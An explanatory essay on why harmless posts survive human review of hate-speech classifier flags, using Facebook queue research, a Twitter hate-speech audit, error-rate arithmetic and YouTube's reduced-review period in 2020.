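# Human review of hate-speech flags from machine-learning classifiers, and why false positives survive it

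## How a flagged post reaches a human reviewer

Content moderation means checking what people publish on an online platform against its rules and removing or restricting what breaks them. Most large social networks forbid hate speech. Definitions vary, but they generally cover words that attack people, or discriminate against them, because of an identity such as religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. No staff could read billions of posts a day, so platforms rely on classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score each post on how likely it is to break a rule. The system flags posts that score above a set threshold as possible hate speech. In many cases, a human reviewer, or moderator, then decides whether the flag is right.

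Human review corrects many of the classifier's errors, but some harmless posts are still removed after one or even two people have checked them. Following a single post from publication to verdict helps show how this can happen.

### From score to verdict

Suppose a woman writes that a stranger on a tram shouted an ethnic insult at her, and she repeats the insult word for word so that her friends know what she heard. Her post is harmless, and hate-speech rules commonly make an exception, or policy allowance, for quoting hateful words to condemn them. A classifier may well flag it anyway. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *HateBuffer*, a study of a tool that softens hateful comments before moderators read them, that commercial models wrongly flag counterspeech (speech that answers or condemns hate) because it shares so much wording with hate speech.

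The classifier gives her post a score of, say, 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using thresholds the platform set beforehand, its software removes posts that score above 0.95 without anyone reading them, does nothing about those below 0.6, and sends the rest, including hers, to a person. These numbers are illustrative, but the arrangement matches platforms' own descriptions. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, Facebook's automated tools estimate how likely a post is to violate the rules, then leave it alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or select it for human review. X, formerly Twitter, chooses between automatic action and human review based on how accurate the model's output has been in the past.

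Outsiders can see less of what happens inside the review system. The fullest account, *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), comes from Facebook engineers and is now several years old. It describes how each flag creates a "job", a reviewing task attached to one piece of content. A user's complaint also creates a job, so one post can give rise to several. In 2020, though, Facebook found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Software sorts the jobs into queues by language, market and suspected violation, and the woman's post joins other suspected hate speech from her part of the world. A reviewer with the right skills eventually opens the job and clears the post, removes it or passes it to a colleague. The review can take from a few seconds to many minutes.

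Jobs do not wait in order of arrival. Facebook's engineers wanted to get the most out of each hour of reviewing, so they ranked jobs by a value that depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the suspected violation is and how long the review will take. One of the formulas that Makhijani and colleagues tested is simple enough to give in full:

priority = *p* + *α* · *c*(*t*)

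Here *p* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the job will need escalation, *c*(*t*) grows with the time the job has waited, and *α* sets the balance between them. A small *α* puts urgent jobs first, and raising it reduces the number of jobs that miss their deadline but makes urgent ones wait longer. Meta now says it prioritizes Facebook content for review by severity, virality and likelihood of violation. A classifier's output therefore helps determine both whether and when a person reads a post.

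If the reviewer removes the post, the woman can appeal. Meta then reviews the decision again, and after that she may be able to turn to the Oversight Board, the body that rules on contested moderation decisions at Meta. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed 197,216 complaints against removals for "hateful conduct", which is Meta's term for hate speech. Meta restored 22,804 posts, or about 12 for every 100 complaints. For nudity it restored about 55 per 100. (Some of the restored posts belong to complaints from earlier periods, so these ratios are approximate.)

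The overturn rate, the share of appealed removals that a platform reverses, is different from the error rate. The low overturn rate for hateful conduct has at least two possible explanations. The first decisions may have been right more often, or whoever handled the appeal may have read the words the same way as the first reviewer. The counts alone are not enough to tell which. They also exclude people who never appeal, and Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some errors are never corrected.

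### Thresholds and the supply of reviewers

A review threshold reflects how much certainty a platform wants before it acts, but it also affects staffing, because lowering the threshold sends more jobs to the same reviewers. Facebook built QUEST, a simulation of its review queues, partly to work out thresholds and staffing together. The program replays past jobs under settings the company has not yet tried, using each job's classifier score, views over time, review time and final label. Ordinary experiments would have been hard to interpret, because reviewers work on several queues and a change in one affects the others.

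In one worked example, reviewers in Texas take on an additional queue. Their work rises about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while the time available for reviewing stays at 1,660 hours, so the share of that time in use goes from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). This happens because jobs arrive unevenly, and a team with almost no idle time cannot catch up after a busy spell.

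Makhijani and colleagues treat thresholds the same way. To judge a change in a threshold, they replay a market's history and look at how many additional jobs arrive and how the other measures change. In a case study of severe content, they also varied the share of jobs sent to people for validation, and the rate of wrong classifications fell as that share grew. The size of the drop is unknown because the published curves use simulated data and Facebook disguised the values on their vertical axes.

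The practical upshot, I would be inclined to call it obvious were it not so often overlooked, is that

 a platform short of reviewers has few good options. It can raise the review threshold and miss more hate speech, let software remove more posts unread, accept longer queues or press reviewers to decide faster. Two of these put harmless posts at greater risk. Meta has since begun to test another way out, large language models in enforcement, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes.

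### Wrong flags and wrongful removals

"False positive" can mean two different things here, and a small table keeps them apart. The counts are invented.

| | All posts | Flagged by the classifier | Removed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,000 | 800 | 760 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 800 |

If a classifier wrongly flags 800 harmless posts, and reviewers clear 760 and take down the other 40, those 40 are wrongful removals. The reviewer false-positive rate is the share of harmless flagged posts that reviewers judge to be hate speech, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The number of wrongful removals on a real platform depends on both this rate and the number of wrong flags.

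Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, 800 out of 1,600, or 50%. The term also applies to the share of removed posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

The base rate is the share of posts in a given set that are hate speech. Across this imaginary platform it is 0.1%, close to the 0.10–0.11% of content views that Makhijani and colleagues reported for Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. A base rate this low makes wrong flags hard to avoid. The classifier in the table leaves more than 99.9% of harmless posts unflagged, but half its flags are still wrong because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 999 to 1.

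### Why hate speech is harder to check than spam

Meta made 923,388 removals for hateful conduct on Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. Automation accounted for 453,083 of them, or 49%, compared with more than 99% of the 10.9 million spam removals. A person was involved in the other 51% of hateful-conduct removals. This is the best current figure for one large platform, but it covers only removals and so leaves out every post that a reviewer read and cleared. The automated 49% also includes copies of posts that Meta had already judged.

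Platforms differ a good deal in how much they rely on human reviewers. Human moderators were involved in 99.75% of hate-speech removals on X, according to the company's transparency report for 2024, cited by Park and colleagues. At TikTok, automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, but that figure covers every kind of violation, not just hate speech.

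Much spam can be identified by repetition or by behaviour, such as how fast an account posts. But to judge hate speech, a reviewer has to know whom the words are aimed at, what the writer meant and whether an exception applies. An insult can be an attack, a joke between friends who share the identity in question, or testimony like the woman's post. The deciding facts may not be in the text. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of research on automatic detection, point out that some judgements require knowledge of the author and the recipient.

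Even researchers with time to spare disagree about what counts as hate speech. Messages that count as hate speech in one well-known dataset would not meet the definition used for another, and Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a re-examination of two widely used datasets that found 10–15% of the human labels questionable. These disagreements affect any claim about accuracy, because accuracy is agreement with labels the evaluator treats as correct, called the ground truth. Park and colleagues describe a model for detecting toxic comments with a reported score of 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.73 after researchers adjusted for how consistently individual annotators judged.

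In their experiment, eighty participants played the part of moderators and judged comments from a Korean hate-speech dataset. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, including the one that saw the comments unaltered. Because the participants were moderating a fictional news site, the result doesn't estimate how well professionals perform, but it does suggest that human reviewers also make mistakes.

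### How the classifier shapes the review

A classifier can influence a reviewer in three ways, and only one of them requires the reviewer to see its output.

The classifier selects what the reviewer reads. In the table above, one post in a thousand on the platform is hateful, compared with one in two in the review queue. A reviewer who spends a working day in that queue may come to expect violations. Better classifiers make this problem worse. If nine flags in ten are right, a reviewer who upholds every flag will be correct 90% of the time but will remove every harmless post in the queue.

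The woman's post arrives in a queue for suspected hate speech, so the reviewer starts by asking whether it is a violation. The post contains an ethnic insult, which suggests that it is. To decide correctly, the reviewer also has to ask how she is using the insult. Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, so a mistake at this stage can teach the model to flag similar posts.

Finally, the software may display a score, a label or highlighted words. Meta states that Facebook's reviewers may have a tool that highlights slurs, along with short explanations of what certain words mean. Park and colleagues cite several studies in which highlighting made moderation faster, but faster verdicts are not necessarily right. Such a tool would highlight the insult in the woman's post but not "he shouted at me".

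Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A reviewer who approves a wrong flag despite clear signs that the post is quoting someone would be making this kind of error. Early research on the bias concentrated on aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would never respond to such an alert that way. Another study found that a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to the bias.

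Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggested answer to pull a person's later judgement toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 in the first group and 45 in the second, though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. People can therefore be anchored by a source they don't trust, and a reviewer who thinks poorly of the classifier may still start from its "hate speech" label and adjust too little.

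## The Twitter audit: how many flagged posts are harmless, and what review leaves behind

A reviewer who leans towards the classifier's answer does little damage when nearly every flag is right, but more as the number of harmless posts in the queue grows. Platforms rarely publish that number. The best outside estimate comes from an audit of Twitter, now X. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started from a record of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. They then drew samples totalling 540,000 original tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries.

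Three trained native speakers independently labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks a protected group, such as one defined by religion or nationality, or promotes violence against it. An offensive tweet is abusive or profane but doesn't target such a group, and Twitter's hate-speech policy did not forbid it. Each tweet received the majority label, but the paper's first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary. These labels are the audit's ground truth.

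Across the eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The audit can't show how many harmless tweets Twitter removed, because Twitter's data didn't distinguish tweets the platform took down from tweets their authors deleted. It does show what a review queue would contain, so we can use it to estimate how many harmless tweets a reviewer of a given accuracy would remove.

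### What the classifier sends to reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used open-source classifiers and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. They found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. They also asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken, for a yes-or-no verdict on each tweet. It caught much of the hate speech but also flagged a great many harmless tweets.

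The classifiers did better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, roughly 16 times as many as in a random sample of that size. But hateful tweets are so rare that most of the top-scoring tweets were still harmless. Suppose 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful. A reviewer who checked the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 hateful tweets and 3,055 harmless ones. That is a precision of 4.5%, or about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

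Many of the 3,055 are unpleasant, and "harmless" means only that the hate-speech rule permits them. Offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% of scores on average, the largest single source of wrong flags. Most of the others quoted or mentioned hate speech, or were misread because of context or spelling. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, gives some examples. One user asked whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Another called emigration a catastrophe, and "emigration" differs from "immigration" by only a couple of letters.

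Such a queue can be worse than published accuracy figures suggest. HateDay measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and runs from 0 to 100%. The models it tested averaged 87.2% on a suite of purpose-written test sentences and 40% on existing academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random sample of real tweets. Hate speech is far rarer in real traffic than in research datasets, and merely offensive language is far more common than hate.

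A platform's own queue may well contain a smaller share of harmless posts. Companies have private classifiers that can draw on a user's history and the surrounding conversation, and they receive user reports. I therefore treat 4.5% as an estimate for publicly available tools at one depth of review, and I expect better results from a well-resourced platform working in English.

### A simulation without reviewer error

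Tonneau and colleagues went on to simulate a pipeline in which a classifier ranks tweets and people review them from the top down. The number of tweets that the reviewers can get through in a day is

*N* = *M* · *r* · *h* / *k*

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the number of tweets each reviews per hour, *h* the hours each works per day and *k* the number of people who review each tweet. The researchers set *r* at 100, *h* at 8 and *k* at 3. A hundred moderators could then settle about 26,700 tweets a day, spending 36 seconds on each reading.

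Each tweet's priority for review was the classifier's score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes) in its first ten minutes. A tweet with no early engagement therefore gets a priority of zero, whatever its classifier score. Two thirds of hateful tweets had none, so this saves reviewers a lot of work. It also means that the harmless tweets most exposed to reviewers' mistakes are the ones people are reading.

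Tonneau and colleagues estimated that the moderators Twitter reported having would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators and cost 7.9% of the company's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, it would take 7,222 moderators and cost 2.6% of that revenue.

These results generously assume that reviewers remove every hateful tweet that reaches them and never take down a harmless one. Adding a second and third reviewer therefore triples the cost without changing the outcome. The researchers included them to keep human error low, since their own annotators had often disagreed, and to get an upper bound on cost. That choice makes sense for an upper bound, but it leaves out any estimate of how much the extra reviewers improve decisions.

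The volumes suggest that it matters a lot. Those 21,665 moderators would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, but people posted only about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages. So the moderators would review at least 5.5 million harmless tweets a day, each with some chance of being wrongly removed.

### What one reviewer leaves behind

The missing step takes three quantities. Let *p* be the queue's precision, *t* the rate at which reviewers confirm real hate speech and *f* the reviewer false-positive rate. In a queue of *n* posts, *pn* are hateful and reviewers remove *ptn* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*n* are harmless, and reviewers wrongly remove (1 − *p*)*fn*. Dividing the correct removals by all removals gives

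precision after review = *p* · *t* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Assume that reviewers confirm 90% of the hateful tweets they see and wrongly remove 5% of the harmless ones. From the queue of 3,200, they would remove about 130 hateful tweets and 153 harmless ones. Review would raise precision from 4.5% to 46%, but more than half of the removed tweets would still be harmless, even though reviewers judged 95% of the harmless tweets correctly.

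On the imaginary platform in the previous section, the same 5% rate meant that only one removal in twenty was wrong, because half the posts in that queue were hateful.

The odds that a post in the queue is hateful are *p* to (1 − *p*), here about 1 to 21. A reviewer's decision to remove it multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, here 18, which makes them 18 to 21, a little worse than even. Wrong removals outnumber right ones in this queue whenever *f* exceeds about 4.3%. In the simulated pipeline, an *f* of 5% with a single reviewer would mean about 278,000 wrongful removals a day, more than the total number of hateful tweets posted.

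A check at Google gives some indication of how realistic 5% is. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a second review of 100 comments that the company's policy raters had labelled as hate speech. The second review agreed with 90% of the labels and suggested that about 2% of the comments might not be violations. Some comments could not be judged without the surrounding conversation.

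That 2% is the share of "hate speech" verdicts that were wrong, which is different from *f*. If half the comments the raters saw were hateful, and they caught 90% of those, an *f* of about 1.8% would produce it. To reach 2% in the Twitter queue, reviewers would have to remove fewer than one in a thousand of the harmless tweets. A low error rate among removals in one queue is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, unless we know the share of hateful posts in each.

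### The cost of reviewing further down the list

To catch more than half of the hate speech, a platform has to send reviewers further down the ranking, where hateful posts are scarcer. Two earlier datasets show how quickly the work grows. HateDay covers the same eight languages and four countries as the audit. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Nigerian tweets and used it to study Nigerian Twitter.

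The precision of a review queue can be calculated, although neither team set out to measure it. An appendix to HateDay gives the share of all tweets that people must review as recall times base rate, divided by precision, so precision is recall times base rate, divided by the share reviewed. The last two columns below use this formula with average base rates, so their values are rough.

| Data | Base rate | Share of tweets reviewed | Share of hate speech caught | Queue precision | Harmless tweets per hateful one |
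|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 audit | 0.29% | 3.2% | 50% | 4.5% | 21 |
| HateDay | 0.7% | 1% | 20–40% | 14–28% | 3–6 |
| HateDay | 0.7% | 10% | about 80% | about 6% | about 17 |
| NaijaHate | 0.16% | 1% | 60% | 10% | 9 |
| NaijaHate | 0.16% | 10% | 76% | 1.2% | 81 |

HateDay's base rate is more than twice the audit's, although the tweets come from the same day, mainly because the two define hate speech differently. HateDay's annotators counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin. Twitter's policy did not protect such groups, so a reviewer who removed that tweet would be right under HateDay's definition but wrong under the policy. Among German tweets, the base rate was 1.0% in HateDay and 0.25% in the audit.

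For Nigeria, the first 1% is about 9,200 tweets a day and contains 60% of the hate speech. A dozen moderators could read that many at the audit's pace of 100 an hour. Reviewing 10%, or 92,000 tweets a day, would take about 115 moderators and raise the share caught to 76%. For English worldwide, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day.

The extra reviewing also puts many more harmless tweets at risk of removal. With the same assumed reviewers (*t* = 90%, *f* = 5%), reviewing the first 1% of Nigerian tweets would yield about 795 correct removals a day and 416 wrong ones. Extending review to 10% would add roughly 210 correct removals and 4,100 wrong ones. These estimates rest on a random sample with only 49 hateful tweets, but a moderate error in the base rate would not reverse so large an imbalance. If a platform wants to remove more hate speech without removing many more harmless posts, improving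 the classifier or the reviewers would help more than reviewing more tweets.

### Asking for a second opinion

An obvious remedy is to remove a post only if two people independently judge it to be hate speech. If their errors are unrelated, two reviewers confirm a hateful tweet 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly remove a harmless one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). In the queue of 3,200, that leaves about 117 correct removals and 8 wrong ones. Precision after review rises from 46% to 94%, but 13 hateful tweets that a single reviewer would have caught stay up. A majority vote among three independent reviewers catches more hateful tweets than requiring two to agree, with about 141 correct removals and 22 wrong ones.

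A second review need not add much work either. If both reviewers must agree to remove a post, the second only checks the posts the first decided to remove, so the 3,200 first reviews lead to about 283 second ones, an increase of 9%.

The estimate of 8 wrongful removals with two reviewers assumes that their errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that one in ten harmless tweets in the queue is misleading, like the post about the tram in the previous section, which contains an ethnic insult for an innocent reason. Each reviewer wrongly removes 41% of these tweets and 1% of the other harmless ones. The average is still 5%, and a single reviewer still makes 153 wrongful removals. But two reviewers now both remove 17% of the misleading tweets, which raises the total from 8 wrongful removals to about 52.

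Nearly all of the 52 are misleading tweets, such as counterspeech, testimony and other quotation, because the second reviewer has caught almost every careless slip. The woman on the tram has a 17% chance of having her tweet wrongly removed after two reviews, whereas multiplying the average rates would suggest 0.25%.

More generally, if *ρ* is the correlation between two reviewers' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always shared), the chance that both wrongly remove a harmless post is

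*f*² + *ρ* · *f* · (1 − *f*)

The same expression with *t* in place of *f* gives the chance that both confirm a hateful one. For the queue of 3,200, with *t* at 90% and *f* at 5%:

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 8 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 119 | 22 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 121 | 51 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 124 | 80 | 61% |
| 1 | 130 | 153 | 46% |

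The example with the misleading tweets corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two reviewers' errors. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of wrongful removals compared with independent errors. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the first reviewer's mistakes. This is roughly what happened when two Facebook reviewers in turn mistook a post about a wampum belt, an Indigenous artwork, for hate speech.

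### When the reviewer and the classifier make the same mistake

The classifier is in effect another reviewer, which has already marked everything in the queue for removal. Human review works well when people can easily spot the classifier's errors. In research from 2020 and 2021, a team ran off-the-shelf classifiers over 681,995 comments on popular YouTube chess channels, after a chess player suspected that talk of "black against white" had got him temporarily banned. Of the flags the team sampled, 82% were wrong. The classifiers are old and chess channels attract little hate speech, so the figure can't be applied to flags in general. But almost anyone who knows the subject is chess would clear such a comment at once.

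Other errors are obvious only to a reviewer who knows the language. NaijaHate reports that a classifier trained on American posts gave very high scores to an ordinary Hausa greeting because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. A Hausa speaker would clear the tweet, but a reviewer who knows only English might mistake the word for the slur and confirm the flag.

Even a fluent reviewer may misjudge the post about the tram, because the insult that raises the classifier's score is also the first thing a person notices. Researchers found evidence of this in real posts on a neighbourhood-based social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism, and so did human users.

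Shared errors also make reviewers look more accurate in tests on random posts than they are in the queue. Suppose 1% of harmless posts on the platform are misleading, but 10% of harmless posts in the queue are, because the classifier gives misleading posts high scores. Reviewers who wrongly remove 41% of the misleading posts and 1% of the other harmless posts would have a false-positive rate of 1.4% on randomly chosen harmless posts and 5% on harmless posts in the queue. A company that tested its reviewers on a random sample would underestimate their false-positive rate in the queue by more than a factor of three.

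Reviewers' decisions also train the next classifier, so the classifier's errors and the reviewers' errors can become more alike over time. A reviewer's background can influence those decisions. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of a member of an ethnic group, who may be more likely to call a joke about that group hate speech. Pairing reviewers with different backgrounds might therefore make their errors less alike, but would also produce more split decisions.

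How a platform organizes the second review also matters. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, point out that when people review in sequence, the later reviewer may be able to see the earlier verdict. They propose testing the effect by showing the verdict to one group of reviewers and hiding it from another. In the arrangement described above, the second reviewer receives only posts marked for removal, and so knows the first verdict even if the screen doesn't show it. Mixing in some posts that the first reviewer cleared would hide the verdict but require more reviewing. It would also lower the share of real violations in the second queue, which can itself change how readily a reviewer judges a post to be a violation, an effect that researchers have studied among Snapchat's moderators.

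### Can training close the gap?

Tonneau and colleagues think the remaining errors stem from human judgement, and that platforms can minimize them through several independent reviews, targeted training and clear guidelines. Their own annotators provide a useful test of this view because they worked under similar conditions. They were native or near-native speakers with annotation experience, followed a detailed codebook based on Twitter's policy, and labelled each tweet independently. The researchers also hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if an annotator missed one.

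Agreement was still only moderate. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly all posts belong to one category. If two people each label 5% of posts hateful at random, they will agree on 90.5% of posts, so agreement on 95% gives a kappa of only about 0.47. In the audit, kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. HateDay's annotators were unanimous on 93.4% of tweets, but most of those tweets were plainly neutral.

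Kappa is a slightly unfair test because it also counts disagreements about whether a permitted tweet was offensive or neutral, which would never lead to a removal. A separate breakdown of 423 hateful tweets is more relevant. All three annotators called 103 of them hateful, which is fewer than a quarter. Two annotators did so for 151, and only one did for the remaining 169.

By these counts, an annotator picked at random would have caught about 61% of the 423 tweets, and two picked at random would both have caught the same tweet about 36% of the time. The worked example assumed 90% for one reviewer and 81% for two. If reviewers behaved like the annotators, requiring two to agree would remove only about 52 of the 145 hateful tweets in the queue, instead of 117. The rule would still protect harmless posts, but a platform under pressure to remove more hate speech would find it hard to keep. The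 comparison is imperfect because annotators reading random tweets may be slower to suspect hate speech than moderators reading a queue of flags.

The breakdown covers only tweets that were finally labeled hateful, so it doesn't show how often annotators gave that label to a harmless tweet. Better agreement wouldn't show this either, because two reviewers who both mistake a quotation for an attack still agree. Training them from the same incomplete guidelines could raise their kappa without correcting the mistake. I find the researchers' optimism persuasive for slips of attention, which independent reviews remove. To avoid errors they share, reviewers would need guidelines that specifically require them to ask who is speaking and why, and enough of the conversation to answer.

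Tonneau and colleagues also expect error rates to be especially low for the most extreme hate speech, where they found the highest agreement. That is plausible, but such posts are a small part of reviewers' work. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples for the eight languages, 60 were violent.

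## YouTube in 2020: removals with fewer human reviewers

When a reviewer clears a wrong flag, the post stays up and nobody outside the platform notices, which makes it hard to measure how many wrongful removals human review prevents. The closest thing to a natural experiment took place on YouTube in spring 2020. The pandemic had sent many of its reviewers home, so YouTube let classifiers remove more videos without a person checking them first.

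### Why YouTube chose to remove too much

Normally, a classifier flags a video as possible hate speech and a person checks whether it breaks the rules, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The reviewer also considers the video's purpose, because YouTube may allow hateful material in an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company, short of reviewers, used its classifiers to "cast a wider net", knowing that this would remove some harmless videos. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos online. YouTube put viewers' safety first, and it could restore wrongly removed videos on appeal.

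YouTube went furthest with violent extremism and child safety, where it deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Removals in these areas more than tripled, and the child-safety removals included dares and challenges posted innocently. To limit the harm to creators, who can lose a channel after three strikes in 90 days, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned more staff to appeals.

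In September 2020 YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*. Benzinga also reported his remark that human decisions were more nuanced, especially on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube also needed those decisions to train its classifiers. Reviewers returned gradually, and in March 2021 YouTube still warned in its latest transparency report that reduced staffing was causing it to remove more permitted videos. Meta, by contrast, has since moved towards replacing reviewers with language models.

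### Removals, appeals and reinstatements

The table gives YouTube's figures for all kinds of violation together. The overturn rate is reinstatements divided by appeals.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Overturn rate | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 4.0 |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 6.7 |
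| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 49% | 14.1 |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 8.1 million | 420,749 | 26,483 | 6% | 3.3 |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 9.0 million | 355,975 | 29,360 | 8% | 3.3 |

The 2019 figures come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. For 2020, the appeals come from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) and the removals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The 161,000 reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The 41,000 for the first quarter is an estimate, calculated as 25% of that quarter's appeals because YouTube says it reinstated that share. The 2023 figures come from YouTube's voluntary *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report* and include a later correction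 to the July–September reinstatements. YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, so the 2019 row is only roughly comparable with the others.

The jump in removals is weaker evidence than it looks. Removals nearly doubled from one quarter to the next, but they were only 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos. Totals also vary widely for other reasons. YouTube removed 4.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2022 and 12.14 million, more than in the lockdown, in the third quarter of 2025.

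The results of appeals are more informative. People appealed at nearly the same rate in the first two quarters of 2020, 27 and then 29 of every 1,000 removals, but their success rate rose from about a quarter to about half. If the second quarter's appeals included as many as the first quarter's, with the same results, the other 159,000 or so would account for about 120,000 reinstatements, a success rate of 75%.

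These figures don't show how many videos YouTube removed without human review. YouTube reports that classifiers were the first to detect 95% of the videos it removed that spring, but the share was already about 90% in late 2019, when a person often checked the flag before YouTube removed the video.

### What else changed that spring

When YouTube reduced human review, it also made its automatic rules stricter for extremism and child safety. Some of the additional wrongful removals may therefore be videos that the old settings would never have flagged, and the figures don't distinguish these from wrong flags that a reviewer would have cleared.

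The videos and the rules were changing as well. YouTube's *Protection from hate and harassment* (2020) reports much heavier use of livestreams during lockdown. It also says the company removed more than 200,000 videos under policies banning harmful medical misinformation about the coronavirus. New rules can produce more removals, and more mistakes, even with a full staff of reviewers.

Appeals may have changed even though the appeal rate stayed steady. A creator who loses a video but receives no strike has less reason to appeal. Three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and many of their owners may not have cared. An appeal reviewer who knows that software made the original decision may also be more willing to reverse it, which would raise the overturn rate even if the classifier made no more mistakes than before.

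One outside count does not rely on appeals. Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of human rights abuses, runs a script every month to check whether the videos it has archived are still on YouTube. It told the Taipei Times (2020) that the share taken down had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of the year. The group called this a rough doubling, though it is closer to an increase of one half. Footage of a war crime can look much like extremist propaganda, and a person has to judge why someone posted it, as with the insult in the post about the tram. A missing video is not necessarily a wrongful removal, and some of the footage may have broken YouTube's rules, but the increase is consistent with the reinstatements.

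### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to read the 49% as meaning that half of the removals that spring were wrong, or that the classifiers were twice as inaccurate as before. Neither follows. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongful removals that people appeal, *b* the share of correct removals that they appeal, and *s* the share of appealed wrongful removals that the appeal reviewer reverses. If the appeal reviewer never reverses a correct removal, then

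overturn rate = *e* · *a* · *s* / (*e* · *a* + (1 − *e*) · *b*)

The error rate is *e*, and the other three quantities depend on how users and appeal reviewers behave. If a platform removes 10,000 videos and 1,000 of the removals are wrongful, *e* is 10%.

| Situation | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal reviewer catches every error | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
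| More rule-breakers appeal | 100 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Appeal reviewer repeats half the errors | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25% |

The error rate is 10% in every row, yet the overturn rate is 50% in one and 25% in the others. At least 900 harmless videos stay removed in each case, mostly because their owners never appealed.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose videos YouTube removes. A professional creator may appeal almost automatically, while someone who uploaded a clip for a few friends may not bother. Some people who broke the rules will appeal anyway, hoping YouTube will restore the video.

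The appeal reviewer can also repeat the original mistake. YouTube gives appeals to a senior reviewer who did not make the first decision, according to the appeals page of Google's *Transparency Report*. This should catch careless errors, but when the senior reviewer makes the same mistake, the wrongful removal counts as correct. Shared errors therefore lower the overturn rate and make the platform appear to be doing better.

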